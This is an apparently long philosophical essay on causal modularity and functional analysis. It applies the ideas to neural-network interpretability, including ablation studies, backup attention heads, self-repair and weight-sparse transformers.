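Causal conservativeness makes modularity more likely. If a part interacts with only two others, changing it can disturb the rest of the system only through those two. For instance, a mechanic can fit a stiffer valve in a fuel rail without worrying about the alternator.

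But conservativeness doesn't guarantee modularity. It limits how many components a part interacts with, whereas modularity depends on whether something else ties the causal relations together. For example, two valves that never touch could be cut from the same sheet of rubber, so that ageing stiffens both at once. Modularity doesn't require conservativeness either. In the imaginary telephone exchange, every telephone interacts with every other, but each connection has its own switch.

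### Toasters and sealed bombs

In *Modularity* (2001), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that many causal systems aren't modular. She distinguishes two meanings of the term. The first is that someone could replace the law for one effect and keep all the other laws. The second is that each effect has a cause of its own, which can set it to any value in its range and affects other things only through that effect. In system A, V is such a cause for Y, since it affects Z only through Y. Z has no such cause, although someone might still be able to replace its equation.

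Cartwright mainly attacks the idea that every effect has its own cause, and uses a toaster as an example. When the toast is done, a lever is released and moves forward, pushing the toast rack open and breaking the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so in a working toaster it moves exactly as the lever does. The lever causes the rack to move, but nothing seems to affect the rack alone.

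Hausman argued that the full cause of an event includes many helping conditions and the absence of many disturbances, and that two effects will rarely share all of these. The bolts, for instance, help to move the rack but have nothing to do with the circuit. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes the toaster one of this design, not a cause operating within it, and that without a particular design there is no law about levers and racks to discover. She adds that disturbances usually destroy the relation between cause and effect, whereas she is looking for something that could move the rack smoothly through its range. Her reply seems right about causes that operate in a normal toaster, but it is less damaging to the idea of replacing laws, because someone could unbolt the rack without changing the lever's effect on the circuit.

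She also complains that universal modularity seems to make it impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse. Such a bomb might work only in a vacuum and be sealed so that any attempt to reach one step of the process disturbs all of them. If modularity is universal, either this device can't exist or the steps inside it don't cause one another, and neither is plausible.

Woodward answers that an intervention needs to be possible only in principle. The moon's gravity causes the tides, though perhaps nothing could change the moon's pull without also affecting the tides in some other way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what matters is that well-supported theories let us work out what would happen if the pull did change. Anyone who understands the sealed bomb's mechanism can likewise work out what would happen if one of its gears jammed.

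The reply deals with the bomb but raises another problem. Cartwright points out that we usually work out how a toaster would behave under an impossible change from our knowledge of the causal connections inside it. In that case, we infer independent changeability from what we know about the causes, so it can't be how we found out about them. This doesn't contradict Woodward, who accepts that his theory doesn't explain causation in non-causal terms, but it does make it harder to hold that modularity is what causation is.

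Cartwright also discusses the philosopher Arthur Fine's suggestion that defenders of modularity have confused a good test for causes with what makes a causal claim true. A surgical intervention is a convenient test, but there are others. In a drug trial, handing someone a pill gives them the drug and also makes them feel cared for, which may help them recover. Researchers usually give the control group a dummy pill and compare the results, so they don't need a way to deliver the drug without the psychological effect. If 60 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 45 per cent with the dummy, and the two effects add up, the drug accounts for 15 percentage points.

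### The carburettor and the choice of variables

Cartwright, in *Causation*, gives an example that is harder to answer. A carburettor mixes gasoline with air for an engine. The suction of the pistons and the setting of the throttle determine the air pressure in the chamber, the pressure determines the airflow, and both help to determine how much gasoline enters. Cartwright writes a law for each step, of the form

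pressure = j(suction, throttle setting; σ)

airflow = g(pressure; β)

where σ and β depend on the geometry of the chamber. The same is true of the numbers in her other laws. One shape makes all of them hold, because a separate mechanism for each would waste space and material. An engineer who wants to change one law has to redesign the carburettor, and that changes the others too.

Suppose an engineer widens the venturi, a narrow passage in the carburettor, to let more gasoline through and so strengthen the effect of pressing the accelerator. Cartwright says this will probably be counterproductive, because it also changes the drop in air pressure that sucks the gasoline out.

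One reply is to choose finer variables. We can make the geometry a variable in its own right:

pressure = j(suction, throttle setting, geometry)

airflow = g(pressure, geometry)

Widening the venturi now changes a variable that several laws share, but not the laws themselves. Moving the sliding block to the moon similarly changed two forces but neither rule, because gravity is weaker there. Cartwright's equations also allow σ and β to depend on factors besides the geometry, though she doesn't list them. Dirt in a nozzle, for example, might change how much gasoline comes out at a given pressure without changing how the throttle affects the pressure.

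A mechanic can also use a coarser description, treating the whole carburettor as one component with suction and throttle setting as inputs and a mixture of air and gasoline as its output. Replacing the carburettor changes how the output depends on the inputs but needn't change how the fuel pump works. The car may therefore be modular at the level of whole carburettors but much less modular inside one.

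We can also reasonably treat modularity as a matter of degree. Woodward never required a generalisation to survive every intervention. His rule for friction, for instance, fails if the block presses hard enough on the slope. A set of causal relations could likewise be independent for small changes but not large ones, or independent in all but two cases. The minimal definition of a mechanism, which drops his modularity requirement, allows such partial independence.

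These replies can make modularity too easy to defend. If a failure of independence always shows that someone chose the wrong variables, no system could ever be a counterexample. This is a serious problem for the claim that modularity is true of all causes, but a smaller one if modularity is a standard that models should meet, because it is often good advice to tell an engineer to keep looking for better variables. A particular model can still fail that standard, because once someone has proposed its variables and equations, an experiment can show that changing one equation changes another.

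### Organisms that compensate

Living things seem to provide many more counterexamples, because they often adjust when something goes wrong. A geneticist may disable, or "knock out", a gene and find that the organism looks normal. Another gene may have taken over, so this result doesn't show that the disabled gene normally does nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple case. Gene complex G₁ normally produces a trait, and while it is active a second complex, G₂, is inactive. If G₁ stops working, G₂ becomes active and produces the trait instead. Writing 1 for active or present and 0 for inactive or absent, we get

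G₂ = 1 − G₁

trait = the larger of G₁ and G₂

The table shows what should happen in four experiments.

| Experiment | G₁ | G₂ | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Knock out G₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold G₂ inactive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Knock out G₁ and hold G₂ inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knocking out G₁ alone makes no difference to the trait. But if the geneticist first holds G₂ inactive, knocking out G₁ removes the trait, and if G₁ is already inactive, the trait depends on G₂. Together, these experiments show what each gene does. The compensation doesn't violate modularity, because the rule that G₂ turns on when G₁ turns off already held before the knockout. The knockout changed the value of G₂ but not its equation, so the compensation is another causal relation to include in the model.

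The same reasoning applies to effects that cancel out. Suppose the second equation of system A were Z = 3Y − 6X. Raising X by 1 would raise Y by 2, which would add 6 to Z, but it would also directly subtract 6 from Z. X would have no overall effect on Z, but an experimenter who held Y fixed would see that raising X by 1 lowers Z by 6.

Feedback loops also call for combined interventions. In a neuron, the voltage across the membrane opens channels, sodium flows in, and the flow changes the voltage, which opens more channels. In experiments published in 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley broke this loop with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen value whatever the current does. They could then measure how the current depended on the voltage. Goodman-Wilson points out that they had to partly understand the mechanism before they could know how to break the loop. Likewise,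 a geneticist who doesn't know about G₂ won't think of holding it inactive.

Compensation that rebuilds the organism is more difficult to accommodate. Suppose an animal without a certain gene develops different tissue as an embryo, so that its adult organs respond to one another in new ways. The equations that describe a normal adult no longer hold for this animal. A larger model could include development and treat the new tissue as one of its effects, and might well be modular, but the model of the normal adult would still describe the altered one poorly. Silencing the gene in an adult for an hour may avoid the problem if the compensation takes weeks. But if it takes a fraction of a second, the experimenter has to find the process that compensates and hold it fixed.

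Compensation is therefore a weak objection to modularity as a definition of cause, because the causal relations in these examples make sense only in terms of what interventions would do. It is a much stronger objection to relying on single knockouts as evidence for an explanation.

### Modularity as a standard for explanations

Cartwright's examples of the bolted rack and the sealed bomb, by contrast, are mostly a problem for the definition. They suggest that one thing can cause another even when nobody can change the relation between them separately, but they don't make the toaster or the bomb any harder to explain. Cartwright still thinks that modularity characterises some causal systems, and that it is worth asking what an intervention on one variable would do in those systems.

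An explanation of the carburettor that listed its laws and left out the shape they all depend on would be true but would still mislead an engineer who wanted to widen the venturi. This suggests a weaker standard than Woodward's. A good explanation should make clear which causal relations can change separately, which change together, and why. An explanation of the carburettor can meet that standard even if none of the laws can change alone.

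Even the full requirement would not be enough to identify good parts. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neuron model, for example, seems to pass Woodward's test. Applying tetrodotoxin to one slice of a neuron could stop that slice from passing on the signal without changing how the next slice would respond if a signal reached it.

Testing for modularity can reveal parts that appear in an explanation but not in the system it describes. Psychologists often explain an ability with a diagram in which arrows connect boxes labelled with mental processes. Many accept that distinct processes should be separately modifiable, but Woodward thinks there is rarely convincing evidence that the processes in these diagrams are. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the diagrams describe genuine mechanisms.

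## How separable the parts of trained networks are

Woodward's doubt about the boxes in psychologists' diagrams applies to any proposed part of a neural network, but networks are much easier to experiment on than people. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat a network's computation as a causal model in which every activation is a variable with its own function. To intervene on an activation, a researcher replaces its function with a fixed value, as in Pearl's procedure. The program runs all the other functions unchanged, so every network is modular by construction at the level of activations.

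Changing a weight is less targeted, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text. Altering an attention head's weights therefore changes what the head does at all positions at once, much as widening the venturi changes several of the laws that describe the carburettor.

Explanations of networks usually cite units larger than a single activation, such as a head or a group of heads, and give each one a job, such as copying a name. Whether these units are separable is an open question. If they are, removing one should take away its contribution and leave the others doing their assigned jobs. An ablation doesn't change the functions in the program, but it may change which units do which jobs.

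### A channel that every later layer can read

The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, is one reason to expect that a network's parts will be hard to separate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes it as a communication channel and a shared memory, which different components can use to store and retrieve information. Every layer can read what any earlier layer wrote. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers often study because of its size, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, so there are 9,504 pairs in which one head's output can directly reach a head in a later layer. By contrast, the fuel rail in Klein's car interacts only with the fuel line and the injectors.

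Klein illustrated his distinction between parts and resources with engines, brains and ordinary computers, but we can also try it on the residual stream. In most respects the stream looks like a resource. Every component uses it, and its total size matters because a wider stream has room for more directions that are nearly at right angles. But unlike portions of gasoline, portions of the stream aren't interchangeable. In the induction circuit, the later head reads information about the preceding token from the directions in which the earlier head writes it, and would miss the same information written in other directions. It seems best to call the stream's capacity a resource and to think of a direction that only a few components use as closer to a part.

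A transformer has nothing that controls access to the residual stream the way an operating system controls access to memory. Training alone determines which components respond to which directions in the stream, and it can easily leave several components able to respond to the same information.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of these heads register the repeated name at the second "John". Four others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it directs the attention of three "name mover" heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output. Two more heads counteract the name movers by lowering the score of whichever name they attend to, which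 may keep the model from being overconfident.

Wang and colleagues measured success by how far the model's *logit* (the score it converts into a probability) for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This preserves information about the grammar but not about which name occurs twice. When they removed every head outside the circuit this way, the difference was still 87 per cent of its normal size.

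Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers from the full model. The difference fell by only 5 per cent, even though these heads had seemed mainly responsible for producing the answer. Eight other heads, which they called "backup name movers", now contributed much of the increase in the score of "Mary". Someone who started with this experiment might well have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

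The backups also reveal a weakness in the usual way of checking a circuit. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that mentions just one will match the model's behaviour perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, *completeness*: the circuit and the full model should still behave alike after a researcher removes the same heads from both. If F is the average difference in scores, C the circuit, M the full model and K the set of removed heads, then

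|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. It was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst choices, they found sets for which it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original difference.

They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backups and the two opposing heads. Although it omitted more of the relevant heads, it matched the undisturbed model better. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. Systems A and B, the two sets of equations that fit the same observations, had the same problem.

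*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces such mistakes to the counterfactual theory of causation, which most interpretability methods assume. In its simplest version, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. This test fails when several causes are each sufficient for E, because E would still have happened if any one of them had been absent.

Mueller adds that this kind of dependence often doesn't carry over from one step to the next. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking, but the hiker doesn't survive because of the boulder. In a network, an early unit can matter for a middle unit, and the middle unit for the output, even though ablating the early unit doesn't change the output. An earlier study of the small model Pythia 70M had found a feature that helps the model continue numbered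 lists, but nothing feeding into it. Mueller looked for units that affected this feature rather than the output, and found earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. If researchers keep only the units whose removal changes the output, they can miss the parts that explain how other parts work.

### Compensation in larger models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that can work without them. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation, though it may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

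McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport someone played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared two measures of the layer's importance. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own addition to the residual stream raises the score of the model's answer if everything else stays fixed. The *total effect* also includes any resulting changes in what later layers do. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since the damage from replacing a layer's output might spread.

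Suppose a component contributes x to the output, and later components contribute f, so that the output is

y = x + f

Removing a component's contribution x might make no difference to the output y for two reasons. In *self-repair*, the contribution f that later components add is zero while x has its normal value, and takes on that value when x is removed. In *erasure*, f is always −x, so the later components cancel x in the intact network and have nothing to cancel once it is removed. McGrath and colleagues found something like each of these. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's favoured answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

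This makes it harder to infer a layer's function from the damage done by removing it. But McGrath and colleagues also found that the layers were fairly loosely coupled. In the examples they examined closely, ablating one attention layer left the direct effects of almost all the other attention layers unchanged. This is some evidence of near-decomposability, although an unchanged effect on one answer's score doesn't show that a layer's whole output stayed the same.

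Removing an entire layer is a drastic intervention, so perhaps smaller ones would give cleaner results. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text from the kind of data used in training. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

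If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score of the right next token, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of every model tested showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction.

Part of the effect has nothing to do with other components taking over. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, which magnifies everything that remains. The score changes by

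(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S is 2 per cent larger than S′. The score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone makes up for more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that it makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The scaling factor multiplies every component's contribution and depends on all of them, so it links the components much as a shared temperature links chemical reactions.

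Much of the rest came from a few neurons in the later MLP layers that had been erasing the head's contribution. These neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that contributed most to self-repair on each of the tokens where it was strongest. No neuron appeared in the lists for more than 16 per cent of those tokens. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

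Rushing and Nanda were less worried about the search for circuits. To decide whether a head belongs to a circuit, a researcher only has to know whether it matters, and a few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial compensation. This seems right for the most important heads, but it is less reassuring for borderline ones, or for narrow tasks where compensation is nearly complete. They also mention informally that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to benefit from self-repair. If this observation holds up, some of the field's best-known parts are more separable than the name movers.

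### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair happens because later components respond to the main part all the time, and that an ablation only makes this response visible. On their view, the word "backup" is misleading because it suggests a spare that does nothing until the main part fails.

Researchers asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. Each statement had a twin that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, the researchers identified a "core" of just one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the twin statement cut the model's preference for the right answer by 53 to 57 per cent.

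An ordinary ablation compares two states, with the core and without it, so it can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the core's signal in steps, using a scale they call the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the activation from the twin statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two and gives no indication of which statement the model is reading. At each dose, they measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer. A backup that switches on would contribute a constant amount until the signal fell below some level, and then more. What they found was close to a straight line,

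contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to it. If own is 1 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes 0.5 normally, 1 when the signal is gone and 1.5 when it is reversed. It looks like a spare that comes into use when the core fails, but the same rule holds throughout.

γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the indirect-object circuit. Of the ten heads the method could reach, seven followed a line, all with negative slopes.

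If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair is less mysterious than it seemed. But their main experiments cover one task, and many smooth curves look nearly straight over a short range. The large share of negative slopes may also reflect the units they chose, which all promote or suppress words related to truth.

The result is consistent with how networks run. A network's weights don't change during an ablation, so it can't rebuild itself as an embryo that lacks a gene can. Any compensation must follow from rules the network already contained, as with the gene complex that becomes active whenever another is inactive. Those rules turned out to be simple enough to state, which wasn't guaranteed.

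The dose also shows that familiar kinds of ablation can do something quite different from removing a signal. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false twin. The table gives the dose from setting that activation to various values.

| Value the researcher sets | Dose if the statement is true | Dose if the statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1 |
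| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −4 | 4 |

Setting this neuron to zero sends an exaggerated signal that the statement is false, four times as far from the neutral midpoint as the signal from a real false statement. A researcher who saw the model's answers change might say that the neuron is necessary for recognising true statements, when the experiment had inserted a misleading signal. Replacing the activation with its average is safer, because the average is usually near the midpoint, but it can still insert a large misleading signal for individual pairs of statements.

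### Layers that cancel each other's work

Later components may oppose earlier ones even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the additions from adjacent layers tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. At that cosine, if the two additions are equally long, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

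A negative cosine could arise just because both layers respond to something earlier. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's addition up and down before the next layer could read it. The next layer's opposition grew roughly linearly with the size of the addition. When they removed the addition, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the removed addition instead, which looks a lot like self-repair.

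The opposition is selective. Some directions in a layer's addition are almost completely reversed in the next layer, while others get stronger. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds features for several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they haven't tested this idea. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones. Training seems to produce the opposition, since in OLMo 7B it was absent after 5 per cent of training and visible after 21 per cent.

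This can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show the pattern. But in the models that do show it, adjacent layers interact strongly, which makes single layers look like rather arbitrary parts. The pattern also makes features harder to interpret. A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer's output may find a feature that the next layer removes, and a researcher who looked only at that output couldn't tell it from a feature that lasts.

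### Finding backups

Researchers can't allow for a backup that they don't know about. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, offer a way round this problem. They remove the parts they know about, and then test every other part to see whether it has become more important:

growth = effect of removing the unit after the known parts have gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

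In the example of the two gene complexes, knocking out G₂ alone has no effect, but knocking it out after G₁ removes the trait, so its growth is 1. A gene unrelated to the trait has a growth of 0. In the intact organism, G₂ and the unrelated gene look the same. Gong and colleagues prove that, similarly, no measure of a single unit in an intact network can always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant unit.

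Gong and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 small. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the difference between the two names by about 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were already contributing in the intact model, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' picture better than the idea of a dormant spare. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57, so the increase in the backups' contribution does support the behaviour.

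The method ranks one of the eight documented backups above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time. The best method that uses only the intact model does so about 67 per cent of the time. Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them would do about as much damage as removing the name movers. The method then ranked the backups no better than chance, which suggests that the backups compensate for the name movers in particular rather than respond to any disturbance.

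The evidence from other cases is weaker. For four kinds of heads, including induction heads, growth correlated positively with a head's contribution to repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used the method to fill in missing heads in circuits for repeated text. The heads it chose did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next most obvious induction heads in only five.

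Gong and colleagues' results also directly measure separability. If two parts contribute independently to a score, the damage from removing both should equal the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as that sum, so these heads are poor candidates for separate parts in this task.

One response is to treat all eleven heads as a single part that moves names. This would make the explanation simpler and more robust, because it wouldn't depend on how much each head contributed. But it works only if the heads also act as a group on other tasks. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text the "backup" heads sometimes move names while the name movers are intact, so a head's place in the group may depend on the sentence.

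### Training networks for separable parts

One could also look for separate parts in a network's wiring, using modularity, the score network scientists use for clusters. Counting connections can't work in an ordinary transformer, because nearly all the weights are nonzero, so almost every possible connection is present. If four nodes are all linked to one another, for example, dividing them into two pairs scores about −0.17, worse than the 0 for leaving them undivided. A researcher can count strong connections more heavily, but a high score still wouldn't show that the clusters have separate jobs, or that removing one leaves the rest working as before.

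A more ambitious approach is to train networks with far fewer connections. *Weight-sparse* transformers are language models trained with most of their weights forced to be exactly zero. This comes close to imposing Klein's third mark directly, since a unit with few nonzero weights can interact with only a few others.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared sparse models with dense ones that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could without losing the behaviour. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. The sparse models also had fewer active entries in the residual stream, the channel their layers share.

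The size of a circuit shows only how few units are enough for a task. Other components may be able to do the same job, as the name movers demonstrate. The researchers therefore also ran the opposite test, removing the few units in each circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks fell severely, as it should if the rest of the network can't compensate. It didn't when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. The result is good evidence that these circuits are necessary, but it doesn't show whether removing one would leave the model's other abilities intact, which full separability would also require.

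Setting most weights to zero brings this improvement but also limits what a network of a given size can compute. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes the sparse models as retaining only "some language modeling capability". The comparison with dense models holds performance fixed, so it doesn't show how much larger or more computationally demanding a sparse model has to be to match a dense one. A clear circuit in a sparse model also doesn't automatically explain the dense models that people use.

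The OpenAI researchers partly address this last problem by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. Training requires a mixture of layers from both models to predict text well. If training succeeds, a researcher could find a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridges to look for its counterpart in the dense one. However, two models can exchange activations successfully and still compute some of them differently, so the counterpart would need its own ablations.

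*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models individually, which isn't true of dense models. But the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so removing even a weight that someone can explain may change several behaviours.

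## Explaining by what parts do and not by what they are made of

An ablation can show that a unit matters to a behaviour without showing what the unit does. To explain the behaviour, researchers also have to identify what each part does and show how these functions combine. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gave the standard account of this kind of explanation.

### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

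On Cummins's view, functions explain the capacities of the larger system, so the heart's pumping explains how blood gets around the body. Most philosophers at the time assumed that a thing's function explains why it is there, for example that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate blood. Cummins objected that an artificial pump can circulate blood too, so the need for circulation doesn't explain why an animal has a heart and not some other pump. Nobody put hearts in vertebrates, so a purpose can't explain why they are there, as it can for a sundial's pointer, which somebody put there to cast a shadow.

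Cummins describes two ways to explain a capacity. One is to apply a general law. For example, an object released under water rises if it weighs less than the water it displaces, because the net force on it is then upward. The other is functional analysis, which breaks the capacity down into simpler capacities that are organised to produce it. An assembly line can build a car even if no worker on it can, because each worker can do one task and the line puts the tasks in order. He calls this organisation a "program", meaning anything one could write as a flow chart. His 1983 book *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* developed the idea for psychology.

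A part therefore has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity. The heart's function is to pump if we are analysing circulation. But we could also analyse the circulatory system's capacity to make a throbbing sound into the noises made by the heart and other parts. That analysis would be true but hardly worth giving. Cummins suggests that an analysis is more interesting the simpler the component capacities are compared with the capacity of the whole, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complex their organisation is. The analysis of the throbbing sound does badly on all three measures, because it only explains a loud noise by several quieter ones.

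Franklin-Hall's quarter-neuron model fails by Cummins's measures, because each slice does on a smaller scale what the whole neuron does. Dividing a transformer into four blocks of layers fails in the same way, since each block turns vectors into other vectors, much as the whole network does. In the textbook model of the neuron, no channel or sac carries a signal from one end of the neuron to the other. Cummins's measures therefore give mechanists a reason to prefer some divisions over others, though he admits that the difference is one of degree. They don't show that an analysis is true, because someone could analyze a capacity into very simple steps that the system never carries out.

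### Leaving out the material

In an electronic circuit diagram, each symbol stands for any object with a certain capacity. Klein makes a similar point about mechanical parts. In his explanation of the hard start, the fuel rail is whatever gets fuel from the pump to the injectors, regardless of its material.

Saying that an explanation can leave out what a part is made of doesn't imply that the part could be made of anything, or even of several different things. In Klein's example of the catalytic converter, the high temperatures and the chemistry leave only a few expensive metals to choose from. He claims only that an explanation of what the converter does can leave out the metal, so discovering that just one metal works wouldn't refute his claim. The metal becomes relevant if the question changes, for instance to why thieves steal catalytic converters.

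### Whether a functional analysis is an unfinished mechanism

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that functional analyses are "sketches of mechanisms" that leave out some of the structure. Once scientists fill in what is missing, a sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation. Psychology would then have no kind of explanation of its own, because psychologists and neuroscientists would be describing the same mechanisms. Piccinini and Craver worry that an analysis with no connection to a system's components is no more than an arbitrary way of dividing up a capacity, or a story about how the system might have worked.

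Shapiro (2017), in *Mechanism or Bust*, answers with an experiment that the psychologist Saul Sternberg published in the 1960s. Sternberg showed people a list of digits, then a test digit, and asked whether the test digit had been on the list. If people check the digits one by one and stop when they find a match, a list of six should take 3.5 checks on average when the digit is there and six when it isn't. But people took equally long in both cases, so Sternberg concluded that they always check the whole list. His conclusion seems to explain why a "yes" is no faster than a "no" without mentioning neurons.

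The explanation could still be wrong. James Townsend showed in the 1970s that someone who compares the test digit with every digit on the list at once, dividing a limited capacity among the comparisons, could produce the same response times. This is the problem that worries Piccinini and Craver, since reaction times alone may not distinguish two quite different processes, though evidence about the brain might.

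Weiskopf (2020), in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, accepts that evidence for a psychological model can come from anywhere, including the brain, but points out that what confirms an explanation needn't be part of it. He also distinguishes two ways of adding detail. Psychologists can describe a model's steps more precisely, for example by saying what information passes between them and in what form, or they can go down a level and ask how the brain carries out each step. Only the first fills gaps in the original explanation, while the second answers a new question. Similarly, we can explain a broken window by citing the stone that hit it, without tracing the stone's history back to the Big Bang. If an explanation were unfinished until it covered every lower level, neuroscientific explanations would be unfinished too.

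Weiskopf also denies that psychological models are mechanistic. The shapes and distances in a drawing of a synapse represent real shapes and distances, but the parts that the boxes in a psychologist's diagram represent could be anywhere in the brain. Similarly, economists can model how central banks affect markets, though it makes little sense to ask where a market is. Piccinini and Craver reply that a structural component can be too widely distributed to describe neatly. Weiskopf thinks that this makes the word "mechanism" cover nearly everything. His complaint has some force against definitions that emphasise location, but less against the minimal definition of a mechanism, which requires organised parts but no particular kind of organisation.

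If the boxes needn't correspond to places in the brain, we need another reason to think they are real, and Weiskopf's is that experimenters can manipulate them. In Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, a "phonological loop" stores words by their sounds and refreshes them by silent rehearsal. People find "man, cat, map, cab, can" harder to remember than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", but similarity of meaning makes no such difference. If they have to keep repeating an irrelevant word aloud while reading the list, the effect of similar sounds disappears, as we would expect if rehearsal turns written words into sounds. These results are good evidence that something in the brain stores sounds, but weaker evidence that the store and the rehearsal are separate parts.

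Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, suggests that the two sides are often explaining different things. Sternberg's result concerns a contrast, why the response took this long and not longer, and the order of events is enough to explain it. Explanations of general types of behaviour can also leave out the objects involved, because the same pattern of events may occur in different materials. Rumana thinks Piccinini and Craver's argument works best when the aim is to explain everything about a single episode of behaviour, because then whatever made a difference to the episode is relevant, including the objects involved.

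Even there, Rumana sees a possible way to keep functional analysis distinct. Psychologists want to know how people give *correct* answers, and what makes an answer correct may lie outside the person's head. In Sternberg's experiment, correctness depends on the instructions and the digits on the list. If tasks are independent of mechanisms in this way, a functional analysis relates a mechanism to something outside it. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* raises a different objection, that Piccinini and Craver give reasons for what functional analyses *should* be, when their conclusion requires a claim about what such analyses are.

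### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) proposes a test for whether a model explains something or only redescribes it, known as the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components.

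One of their cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger movements. If people move their index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, their fingers suddenly start moving as mirror images instead. The model describes this with one equation,

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

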